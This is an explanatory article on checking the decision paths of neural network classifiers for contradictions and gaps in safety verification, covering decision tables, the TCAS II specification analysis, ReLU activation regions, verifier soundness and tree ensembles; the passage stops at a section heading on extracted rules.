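# Checking a neural network classifier's decision paths for contradictions and gaps when verifying its safety

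## What consistency and completeness mean, and what changes for a learned classifier

A classifier is a function that scores each of several classes and returns the class with the highest score. Given the pixels of a photograph, it might score "chair", "television" and "sofa"; given readings from an aircraft's sensors, it might score a handful of steering commands. To build a neural network classifier, engineers choose an arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure adjusts the constants in them until the scores fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the function down as rules. If a wrong answer could hurt someone, the classifier's makers may want a mathematical proof that it never gives certain answers in certain situations. The field of neural network verification tries to provide such proofs.

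Engineers who write decision rules by hand have long checked them for contradictions and for cases that no rule covers. A set of rules is consistent if it has no contradictions and complete if it has no gaps. Verification researchers adopted both words, but "complete" now has at least five meanings in work on neural networks, so researchers can easily prove completeness in one sense and claim it in another.

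### Scores, ReLUs and safety properties

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network as a graph of operations on real numbers. Many of these operations are affine, meaning they multiply their inputs by constants and add another constant. Others are activation functions. The most important one here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. For example, an affine step that computes 2x + 1, followed by a ReLU, gives max(0, 2x + 1). The ReLU is on when x is above −1/2, giving 2x + 1, and off otherwise, giving 0. Each ReLU is therefore a two-way branch, like an "if" in an ordinary program, and the branches an input takes through the network determine that input's path.

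A warehouse robot must choose between "stop" and "go" from a single input x, the distance to the nearest obstacle, which ranges from 0 to 10 metres. Its network has one ReLU, h = max(0, x − 2). The score of "stop" is always 1 and the score of "go" is h. The network therefore chooses "go" at 5 metres, where h is 3, and "stop" at 2.5 metres, where h is 0.5. The classes tie at exactly 3 metres, where the margin (one class's score minus the other's) is zero.

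Proving an ordinary program correct often means showing that it computes a function with an independent definition, such as the factorial. Albarghouthi regards this as unrealistic for neural networks. Nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising a cat, which is why people train a network to do it. Verification instead checks particular properties, each with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A property holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. A safety property is a property of this form that the network must satisfy for every input in a stated region.

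The most-studied property is local robustness, under which every input within a set distance of a given input must get the same class. Others come from the task. For a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders, which Katz and colleagues began to study in 2017, one property covers an intruder that is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the aircraft itself is fast: the score for doing nothing must then stay below 1,500. (In that network the lowest score wins, against the usual convention, so a low score favours doing nothing.)

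An input that meets a property's precondition but violates its postcondition is called a counterexample, and a single one proves the property false. Suppose the robot's owners require "stop" at every distance up to 4 metres. At 3.5 metres, "go" scores 1.5 and "stop" scores only 1, so the property is false.

### The two checks on a decision table

Each row of a decision table is a rule that pairs a condition on the inputs with an outcome. A reader looks for the row whose condition fits the case. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) uses a table with two inputs, income and loan size. An applicant with an income of 500 who asks for a loan of 4,230 matches row B and gets that row's outcome.

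The table's conditions are c₁, …, cₙ, one for each row. The table is consistent if cᵢ ∧ cⱼ ("cᵢ and cⱼ") is false for every input whenever rows i and j have different outcomes. It is complete if c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₙ ("c₁ or … or cₙ") is a tautology, a formula that is true for every input. Suppose a lender refuses incomes below 1,000 and accepts incomes above 1,000. The table is incomplete because it gives no outcome for an income of exactly 1,000. If the lender changes the second rule to accept incomes of 900 or more, the table becomes complete but inconsistent, because it both refuses and accepts an income of 950.

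Calvanese and colleagues treat the checks as geometry problems. Each input column is an axis, each rule is a box, a contradiction is an overlap between boxes, and a gap is space that no box covers. Their algorithms find both faults without first dividing the numbers into bands, which some earlier tools required. The checks can therefore handle continuous inputs, and neural networks are a different problem for other reasons.

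Whether overlapping rows make a decision table inconsistent can depend on a policy set for the whole table, separately from the rows. In DMN, a standard business notation for decision tables, the "unique" policy allows at most one row to match an input. The "any" policy allows several rows to match if they give the same output. Under the "priority" policy, the highest-ranked match is used, so overlaps do no harm.

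Engineers who model control systems in Simulink, a widely used design environment, still often specify their requirements in tables, according to *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026). Each requirement has a precondition over the inputs and a postcondition over the outputs. A safety property for a neural network has the same form.

### TCAS II

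In 1996, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published an automated analysis of parts of the specification for the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which watches the airspace around an aircraft and takes evasive action when a collision is imminent. US rules require it on commercial aircraft that carry 30 or more passengers. The specification, a little over 400 pages long, describes the system as a set of state machines. Each transition between states has a guard, a condition that must hold before the system may take that transition. *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements* (Czerny and Heimdahl, 1998) restates the two tests from the 1996 work. The OR of the guards on all transitions out of a state must be a tautology, a formula that every input makes true, and the AND of any two of those guards must be a contradiction, a formula that no input makes true.

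Heimdahl and Leveson call a specification d-complete if it gives a behaviour for every possible input and input sequence. This is much weaker than completeness in the everyday sense. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, calls absolute completeness probably unattainable, since "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". She also warns that a set of guards can pass the tautology test even if assumptions about the environment were left out.

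They also required the specification to be a mathematical function from the present state and input to the next state. A function assigns exactly one value to each element of its domain, so it is both complete (at least one value) and consistent (at most one). Checking also takes much less work, because functions combined in the right way form another function. Analysts can therefore check small parts separately and apply the result to the whole, without listing every state the system could reach. The number of those states grows exponentially with the size of the specification.

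The analysis found both gaps and contradictions. In state ASL-1, some combinations of inputs had no transition, so the specification didn't define how the system should respond. Elsewhere, the same condition allowed a move to either ESL-5, a sensitive warning level, or ESL-2, at which the system gives no advice to manoeuvre. Two manufacturers could have followed the specification and built units that behaved differently, one advising the pilots to manoeuvre and the other not. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, report that the tool detected errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

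The tool also reported many errors that did not exist. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later experience report on the same line of work, traces them to the first implementation, which simplified every formula to propositional logic. In propositional logic, a comparison between numbers becomes a letter that can be true or false. Czerny and Heimdahl give the example of x − y > 1200 and x ≤ 1200 + y, which no numbers can satisfy together. Once the tool replaces these comparisons with the letters p and q, it treats them as if both could be true and reports a conflict.

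Czerny and Heimdahl's analysis of one pair of TCAS II guards produced over four million reports of potential inconsistencies. They looked for a missing fact and found that whenever a certain input variable is true, the state machine that tracks another aircraft's altitude reporting must be in the state "Yes". When they added that fact and switched on procedures for simple arithmetic, all four million reports disappeared. A theorem prover, which can reason about arithmetic, had run on the same pair for more than a day before they stopped it. With the missing fact added, it finished in 44.87 seconds.

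After the theorem prover had run, nine other pairs of guards still had between one and 46 reported conflicts, and manual inspection seemed to confirm them. The specification's maintainers then pointed out that, in their reading of the language, a transition out of a higher-level state takes precedence over one out of a lower-level state. Under that convention, none of the conflicts was real. The analysed model had left out this convention, which is the same priority policy as in the decision tables.

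Spurious arithmetical conflicts also matter for neural networks. Whether a ReLU is on or off depends on a numerical inequality, so an analyst who treats a network's ReLUs as independent switches will count combinations that no input can produce.

### Tables for a reactor and an aircraft

Heitmeyer and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory applied the same two checks, which they call Disjointness and Coverage, to SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a tabular notation for requirements. Their example is a system that controls coolant injection into a reactor core. Injection is on when the water pressure is too low, unless the operator has overridden it, and off at any other pressure. In a version of the table with a deliberate error, both entries in the low-pressure row read "Overridden". At low pressure, this table requires injection to be both on and off when the operator has overridden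 the system, which violates Disjointness. It specifies neither when the operator has not, which violates Coverage and leaves injection undefined when the core needs coolant.

They then ran their tool on the requirements for the flight program of the A-7, a naval aircraft. A team of computer scientists and a team of the engineers who maintained the program had both reviewed this document carefully. In 36 condition tables the tool flagged 19 errors, of which 17 were real, all of them gaps. In the much larger tables that govern mode changes it found 57 overlaps, though a few probably involve events that cannot happen. The whole analysis took 245 seconds on a 1990s workstation.

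Reviewers had caught the contradictions in the condition tables but not the gaps. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that everything needed to spot a contradiction is on the page, whereas spotting a gap requires knowing every value a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or missing from it. Nine of the 17 gaps concerned a variable with three possible values, of which the tables covered only two. Another three arose when a revision increased the number of steering phases from three to four without updating some of the tables. Leveson cites psychological experiments that also found omissions hard to notice. People who worked from an incomplete diagram did worse than people who had no diagram, and both experts and novices overlooked what the diagram left out.

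### What a trained network passes for free

A trained classifier passes both table checks by construction. Let wᵢ be the condition "class i has the highest score". The network computes scores for every input, and any finite list of scores has a highest one, so w₁ ∨ … ∨ wₙ is a tautology. For i ≠ j, wᵢ ∧ wⱼ is true only when classes i and j tie for the highest score. A fixed rule for ties, such as choosing the class that comes earlier in the list, removes that exception.

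Albarghouthi assumes that two classes never tie for the highest score. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count an input as safe if the required class has the highest score, even when another class ties with it. This choice can determine whether a property holds. Suppose the robot must stop at every distance up to and including 3 metres, and "stop" and "go" tie at exactly 3 metres. The robot passes under Szász and colleagues' definition, but fails if its software resolves ties in favour of "go".

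Completeness and consistency do not show that a network is safe. The robot's network gives exactly one output at every distance, yet at 3.5 metres that output is "go" when the robot's owners want it to stop. A network that output "go" for every input would also be complete and consistent.

Albarghouthi describes the aircraft network as a compressed form of a very large table of rules. If the people writing such a table forget a situation, they leave a gap that a tool can point to. A tautology check can't find the same oversight in a network, because the network computes scores even for situations that the people training it forgot. It uses the same constants as for every other input and returns a class that looks like any other answer.

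Questions about contradictions and gaps therefore have to go to other places, and "complete" has a separate meaning in each.

| Place | What "complete" means there | What incompleteness looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled paths | Every input in the domain follows at least one path in the model | Some behaviour of the network escapes the analysis |
| Extracted rules | Every input in the domain meets the condition of at least one rule | Some inputs have no rule |
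| Set of properties | Every hazard on an agreed list has a property that forbids it | A dangerous answer breaks no property |
| Verifier | Given enough time, it always answers "proved" or "violated" | It answers "unknown" |
| Input domain | The regions that have proofs together fill the domain | Nobody has a proof for some of the inputs |

The vocabulary for modelled paths can confuse newcomers because "complete" has a different meaning there than in decision tables. To reason about a network, a verifier can translate it into a logical formula that relates inputs to outputs. Albarghouthi calls a translation sound if it includes every behaviour of the network, and complete if it adds none that the network lacks. In the table above, as in most discussion of cases, "complete" means that nothing is missing, which is what Albarghouthi calls sound.

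Extracted rules are short, readable statements derived from a network to describe what it does. They form a new decision table that can have overlaps and gaps, so the consistency and completeness checks become useful again. Any faults these checks find are in the description of the network. A rule set that passes both checks may still disagree with the network, so its fidelity, or how closely it matches the network, needs to be measured separately.

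A set of properties is consistent if all of them can hold together. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this definition to written requirements by translating them into one logical model and using an automatic solver to check whether anything satisfies them all. If nothing does, the solver can identify a subset that conflicts. Completeness is harder to define. ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, requires both, but *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) observes that one can define completeness only relative to something else, such as the result of a hazard analysis.

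Network verification has a common format, VNN-LIB, which expresses properties as linear constraints on inputs and outputs, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. People still have to decide which properties to write. Albarghouthi says the published properties for the aircraft network do not account for every scenario, and he is among those who think specifying properties is harder than verifying them.

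A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property, and its soundness matters more than its completeness. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues allow it three answers, true, false and unknown, and call it complete if it answers "true" for every true property. *E-Globe* (2026) uses a definition closer to the one in the table, under which a complete verifier either certifies the property or finds a counterexample in every instance. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for a sound verifier that always finishes. If it answers "true" for every true property, any other answer means that the property is false, although the user may still lack a counterexample.

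Incomplete verifiers typically compute bounds that are guaranteed to enclose the network's real outputs. When the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the result is what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. This result is inconvenient but harmless, as long as nobody reports it as a proof.

A verifier can be complete without being sound, so it is worth checking for both. Szász and colleagues point out that a program is complete if it searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none. A true property has no counterexamples, so the program always confirms it. But the program is unsound, because it also answers "true" when a counterexample exists and the search misses it.

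The input domain is the set of inputs that a claim covers. For local robustness, it is the small neighbourhood of one chosen input. At the other extreme, Albarghouthi considers requiring two image classifiers to agree on every possible image, but finds this far too strong because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. Someone therefore has to set the domain's boundary, and Leveson's warning about unstated assumptions applies to networks as much as to tables. The robot's domain runs from 0 to 10 metres. If its distance sensor reports 999 when it loses the signal, that value lies outside the domain and no proof covers it, but the network still scores it and returns "go" by a margin of 996.

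## Writing the classifier's paths as logical conditions

To prove something about a classifier, an analyst must first write it in logic. This is fairly easy for networks built from affine steps and ReLUs, because a ReLU is linear in each of its two states, on and off. An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off for that input. Under any one pattern, the network has no branches left, and its scores are linear formulas in the inputs.

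### One inequality for each ReLU

The warehouse robot's network has a single ReLU, which receives x − 2, so two patterns describe all of the network's behavior. When x > 2, the ReLU is on, "go" scores x − 2, "stop" scores 1, and the margin of "stop" over "go" is 3 − x. When x ≤ 2, the ReLU is off and the margin is 1.

For a larger network, the analyst picks a pattern and works through the layers in order, keeping a linear formula for every value. If the pattern has a ReLU on and its input is g(x), the analyst records the inequality g(x) > 0 and passes g(x) forward. If the pattern has the ReLU off, the analyst records g(x) ≤ 0 and passes 0 forward. The next affine step multiplies these formulas by constants and adds them up, so the results are also linear. After the last layer, the analyst has one inequality for each ReLU and one linear formula for each score. The inequalities joined by "and"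 form the path condition, which an input must satisfy to follow that path.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write the on and off settings of a layer as a matrix D, with a 1 on the diagonal for each ReLU that is on and zeros everywhere else. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ hold the constants that multiply and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the constants that add, a network with two hidden layers computes

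A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Once D₁ and D₂ have fixed values, this multiplies out to a single matrix times x plus a single vector.

In a deep network, the inequality that a ReLU contributes to a path condition depends on which earlier ReLUs are on. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with inputs x and y and two layers of three ReLUs. The first layer receives x, y and −y, and one ReLU in the second layer receives the first layer's second output minus its other two. If x and y are both positive, the first layer outputs x, y and 0, so this ReLU receives y − x and is on when y − x > 0. If x is negative and y is positive, the first layer outputs 0, y and 0, so the same ReLU receives y and is on when y > 0. The analyst therefore has to fix the settings of the earlier layers before writing the inequalities for later ones.

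Many classifiers end with a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials preserve order and every class has the same divisor, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. An analyst who only needs the predicted class can stop before the softmax, as *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) does.

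### Why the regions fill the domain

The inputs that satisfy a path condition form a region bounded by linear inequalities, so with two inputs it is a convex shape with straight sides, and with more inputs it is the higher-dimensional equivalent. Together, the regions pass both checks for decision tables.

They leave no gaps, because any input can go through the network, and at each ReLU the incoming value is either positive or not. Every input therefore has a pattern and satisfies that pattern's condition. They also have no overlaps. Take two different patterns and find the first ReLU, in layer order, where they disagree. All the earlier settings match, so both path conditions contain the same formula g(x) for that ReLU. One requires g(x) > 0 and the other g(x) ≤ 0, which no input can satisfy together. (At a later ReLU the two formulas might differ, and the argument would fail.)

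An input that puts some ReLU at exactly zero lies on the edge between regions, and a convention decides which region it belongs to. Stargalla and colleagues count a ReLU at zero as off, while *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) counts it as on. Its example is a small network whose two ReLUs receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Both ReLUs receive zero along the line x₁ = x₂, so the line belongs to the pattern with both ReLUs off under the first convention and to the pattern with both on under the second. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses closed regions, which include their edges, so neighbouring regions share them. The choice does not affect the scores, because a ReLU that receives zero outputs zero whether it counts as on or off.

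Many patterns have no region because their inequalities contradict each other. These infeasible patterns contain no inputs, so deleting them is safe. Deleting a feasible pattern by mistake leaves a gap in the model, and any proof based on that model does not cover the inputs in the gap. Keeping infeasible patterns by mistake can produce false alarms, like the spurious conflicts in TCAS II.

### A network with three ReLUs

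Suppose the robot gets a new network with two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has three ReLUs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5)

"Stop" scores h₁ + h₂ and "go" scores h₃ + 0.2.

When h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off, the first ReLU gives the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1, and the second gives x₁ > x₂. The third gives x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5, which is redundant because x₁ > x₂ makes x₂ − x₁ negative. "Stop" scores (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − 1, and "go" scores 0.2. The margin is 2x₁ − 1.2, so the second reading doesn't affect the class on this path.

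Three ReLUs have 2³ = 8 patterns. The margin in the table is the score of "stop" minus the score of "go", and the last column gives the fraction of the input square that each region covers.

| ReLUs on | Path condition | Margin | Class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5 | −0.2 | Go | 3/16 |
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 | Stop if x₁ + x₂ > 1.2, go if less | 3/16 |
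| h₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 | Stop if x₁ − x₂ > 0.2, go if less | 1/4 |
| h₃ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 | x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 | Go | 1/16 |
| h₁, h₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 2x₁ − 1.2 | Stop if x₁ > 0.6, go if less | 1/4 |
| h₁, h₃ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 | 2x₁ − 0.7 | Stop if x₁ > 0.35, go if less | 1/16 |
| h₂, h₃ | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 | None | Infeasible | 0 |
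| h₁, h₂, h₃ | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 | None | Infeasible | 0 |

The last two patterns are infeasible because h₂ is on only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and h₃ is on only when x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 0.5. The shares of the other six regions add up to 1. The margin never exceeds 0.8 on the feasible paths. If the infeasible pattern with only h₂ and h₃ on stayed in the model, its margin formula, 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3, would give 2.3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which the network cannot produce.

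Four of the six regions contain both classes, so knowing an input's path is not always enough to know its class. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* used this to attack image classifiers. Its tool, DeepCheck, computes the path condition for an image and holds all but a few of the pixels fixed. It then uses a solver to search for new values of the free pixels that satisfy the same path condition, and so keep the same activation pattern, but give another class a higher score.

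### Ties

In the region where only h₁ and h₂ are on, the margin is zero at x₁ = 0.6. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, for instance, h₁ and h₂ are both 0.1, so each class scores 0.2. The other three regions that contain both classes also have ties, and the ties in all four regions form one unbroken line across the square. The line starts at (0.2, 0), slopes up to (0.6, 0.4), rises vertically to (0.6, 0.6), slopes back to (0.35, 0.85) and then rises vertically to the top edge at (0.35, 1). The network outputs "stop" everywhere to the right of the line and "go" to the left. The line bends exactly where it passes from one region to the next, because each region has a different formula for the margin.

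Neighbouring formulas give the same scores on the edge between two regions, so the edge can be assigned to either region. When two classes tie, the robot still has to stop or go, and the formulas don't determine which. If the analyst writes "stop when the margin is at least 0" and "go when the margin is at most 0", every point on the tie line gets two classes and the model is inconsistent. If the analyst writes "more than 0" and "less than 0" instead, the tie line gets no class and the model is incomplete. Exactly one of the two conditions has to include zero, whichever matches the robot's software.

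Whether a property holds can depend on how ties are broken, as with the one-sensor robot at 3 metres. Here, the robot meets a requirement to stop whenever x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6 only if ties go to "stop". A verifier that leaves out the tie-breaking rule may therefore prove the requirement for a robot that violates it.

Ties limit robustness properties too. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out that a classifier always has inputs so close to a class boundary that a small change moves them across it. A classifier that uses more than one class on a connected domain therefore cannot be robust at every point. Robustness can hold only for inputs that are further from the boundary than the allowed change.

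### Listing paths by symbolic execution

Eight patterns are few enough to check by hand. For larger networks, researchers borrowed symbolic execution, a method for analysing ordinary programs. It runs the program with symbols instead of numbers, follows both branches at every "if", and records the condition for each branch.

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, first rewrite the network as a program that contains only linear assignments and "if" statements, one for each ReLU. The program has no loops, so every path ends. Executing it symbolically produces a decision tree with an inequality at each fork and a linear formula at each leaf. This tree gives the same output as the network for every input, so in the terms used for decision tables it is complete and consistent. The tree can be enormous, and Schlüter and Nolte expect that size will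 probably always be a problem for full trees. They note that most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons.

The simplest way to list feasible paths is to write out every pattern and test each one. Böing, Howar and colleagues tried this in *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (2022) on a network with 19 ReLUs, which has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 nominal paths. The run had not finished after five days. They then tested partial paths after each layer. If the inequalities from the first layer contradict each other, adding later ones cannot resolve the contradiction, so the program drops every path that begins that way. With this change, the search took five hours, or 50 minutes when they ran the tests in parallel.

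They also compared two ways of checking a property on a network with 38 ReLUs. One was to list the feasible paths, then use a solver to check each path for an input that satisfies the path condition and violates the property. The property holds if no path has such an input. The other was to give a solver the whole network and the property as a single problem. They used two solvers for this, MathSAT and Z3, which both decide whether a formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied.

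| Method | Time on the 38-ReLU network |
|---|---|
| List the feasible paths (once per network) | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the listed paths | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Whole problem in MathSAT | 43 minutes |
| Whole problem in Z3 | 5.9 days |

For a single property, listing the paths was faster than Z3 but about 21 times slower than MathSAT. However, the list can be reused for other properties of the same network. Each further property then takes about five and a half minutes to check, compared with 43 for MathSAT. If other properties take similar times, by the 24th property the time saved makes up for the 15 hours spent listing the paths. Measured in processor time, this could take many more properties, because the listing ran in parallel on a server with 72 processors. Retraining also changes the constants in the inequalities, so the old list no longer describes the network.

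Böing and colleagues report that about 1% of patterns were feasible in their tests. That is plausible for 19 ReLUs, where 1% is about 5,000 paths. It can hardly be true of the larger network, where 1% of 2³⁸ patterns is 2.7 billion, because checking that many in 5 minutes 25 seconds would take more than eight million solver calls a second. The feasible share there must have been far smaller, which favors the method but makes the 1% figure a poor guide to other networks.

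### Moving from region to region

Later methods avoid most infeasible patterns by starting from a real input. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) computes the input's pattern, then flips one ReLU at a time and uses linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to test whether the new pattern has a region. Each region it finds becomes a new starting point, and the search ends when no unvisited neighbours remain. For deep networks, it explores the first layer's regions, then the smaller regions inside each, continuing layer by layer. The paper proves that the search finds every region in a convex domain.

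Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues report the fastest results in *Hyperlyve* (2026). They developed their tool to prove that control systems are stable. It can explore separate regions on separate processors without exchanging information between them, because each region of one layer lies inside exactly one region of the layer before. Their networks include one from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied.

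| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 4.6 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 |

These regions lie inside a chosen domain, and a larger domain could contain more. Even so, the ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, took eight seconds, compared with 15 hours for 38 ReLUs. Two other tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds on the same ACAS Xu network, and neither finished Rejoin within an hour.

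Listing regions can now be worthwhile even for checking a single property. Yarbrough and colleagues completed a stability proof for a two-jointed robot arm in 143 seconds by listing regions, while two leading verifiers that treated the domain as a whole ran out of time after an hour. On another system, one of those verifiers was slightly faster than listing. Stability proofs are also well suited to the method, because they combine the network with non-linear equations of motion, and the network is linear within each region.

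Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their search finds every region, but the proof assumes that the search is exact. The algorithm they present skips any region whose largest inscribed ball has a radius at or below a small tolerance, so the tool could in principle miss a very thin region despite the proof.

### How many regions a network can have

The simplest bound comes from counting patterns. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ regions. Geometry gives a better one for a single layer, where each ReLU switches along a flat boundary: a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, a plane if there are three. According to Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky shows that n such boundaries divide a space with d dimensions into at most

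C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three lines in a plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The robot's network has only six because the lines for h₂ and h₃ are parallel.

Each further layer cuts up the regions of the layer before, so one can bound a deep network by multiplying the layers' bounds together. For layer l the sum runs up to d_l, the smallest number among the inputs and the widths of the layers so far, because a narrow layer compresses everything that passes through it. Serra and colleagues tighten this product. A ReLU that is off passes on only zero, so a region in which many ReLUs are off leaves fewer dimensions for later layers to cut. Their bound for L layers of widths n₁, …, n_L is the sum of

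C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which each j_l is at least zero and no larger than the number of inputs, the width n_l, or n_k − j_k for any earlier layer k.

The network in Stargalla and colleagues' example has two inputs and two layers of three ReLUs. Counting patterns gives a bound of 64, multiplying the layers gives 7 × 7 = 49, and the tighter formula gives 40. The network has seven feasible patterns, but two cover just a half-line each, so only five regions have area.

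The gap is much wider for ACAS Xu. A network with its 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The product over six layers of 50 ReLUs with five inputs lowers the limit to about 2 × 10³⁸, and the trained network had 39,835 regions in the domain that Yarbrough and colleagues used. A tighter limit would still leave most of that gap, because Serra and colleagues also cite a lower bound on the maximum, which is about 2 × 10³¹ for this shape. Some choice of constants would therefore produce at least that many regions, so the small count depends on the constants that training produced, as well as on the domain.

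*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) suggests that such small counts are normal. It proves an upper bound on the average number of regions for networks with random constants, and finds in experiments that the number stays far below the maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would help. Yarbrough and colleagues summarise the expected growth as mᵖ/p!, for m ReLUs and p inputs. For a fixed p, this grows much more slowly than 2ᵐ. But p is the exponent, which helps explain why the successful listings involve a handful of sensor readings rather than photographs with thousands of pixels.

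*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an algorithm with a similar guarantee. The algorithm lists all full-dimensional regions and then decides whether a property holds. Its running time grows as a power of the network's width, where the exponent is the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs. The running time is therefore polynomial in the width when the depth and the number of inputs are fixed.

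Listing a network's regions is slow mainly because there are so many of them, and finding each region's neighbours is rarely the bottleneck. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all choices of constants, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width or depth. A region of a five-input network like ACAS Xu therefore has at most ten neighbours on average. Stargalla and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can count the regions exactly, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region.

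Published counts of linear regions are not always comparable, because the literature defines "linear region" in different ways. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions. Some authors count every feasible pattern, some count only those whose regions have area (or volume), and others merge neighbouring regions that have the same formula. Stargalla and colleagues give an example network with seven regions under the first of these definitions and three under the last. For a proof that has to cover every path, it is safest to list every feasible pattern separately.

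### Trees, binary networks and smooth activations

Some classifiers have cases that are easier to list. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as x₁ ≤ 3, and each leaf holds fixed scores. If every test involves a single input, the leaves divide the domain into boxes that don't overlap, much like the rows of a sound decision table. Tree ensembles, which add the scores of many trees, are more accurate but have more cases. B trees of depth d have up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves, most of which may be infeasible. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani give the example of a path in one tree that requires x ≤ 0 and a path in another that requires x > 5. Checking feasibility only requires comparing each input's lower and upper limits, whereas a ReLU network requires linear programming.

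Their tool, VoTE, checked tree ensembles that predict collisions between two vehicles from six inputs. An ensemble of 25 trees of depth 20 nominally has 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of paths, but VoTE checked robustness around every test sample in 42 minutes. When they trained a forest of the same size on noisier data, the check took almost 15 hours, apparently because more of the branches reached full depth. These checks covered only small boxes around the samples. They consider the method practical for data with few inputs, but it performed poorly with many.

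Tie-breaking matters even more for tree ensembles. In a ReLU network, a tie usually occupies a line or surface. An ensemble's scores are constant across each box, so if two classes tie for the highest score at one point in a box, they tie throughout it.

Binarized networks replace most of the arithmetic with operations on values that can only be 0 or 1. If the inputs are binary too, the network is a formula in propositional logic with a finite list of possible inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe two research groups that checked such networks with SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. A program can also compile the network into a decision diagram, a graph that tests one input at a time and merges tests that lead to the same outcomes. For example, a unit that outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1 has a full table of eight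 rows, but its diagram needs only four tests, because the third input matters only when the first two differ, and both ways of differing can share one test. From the diagram, a program can count the inputs that lead to each class without listing them. However, the diagram can be hard to build, because some functions have no small diagram.

Smooth activation functions can't be divided into linear pieces. The sigmoid, which Albarghouthi defines as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises gradually from 0 to 1 and is not linear on any interval. A sigmoid network has no branches, so in one sense every input follows the same path. That path trivially covers all inputs, but its formula contains nested exponentials that linear methods can't solve. Schlüter and Nolte conclude that repeated non-linear functions make symbolic execution impossible in general. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani review two early attempts to check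 smooth networks with general-purpose solvers, neither of which succeeded on networks of realistic size. An analyst can replace each sigmoid with a chain of straight segments and list the paths of the resulting network, but applying the results to the original network also requires a proven limit on how far the two can differ.

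## Checking extracted rules for contradictions and gaps

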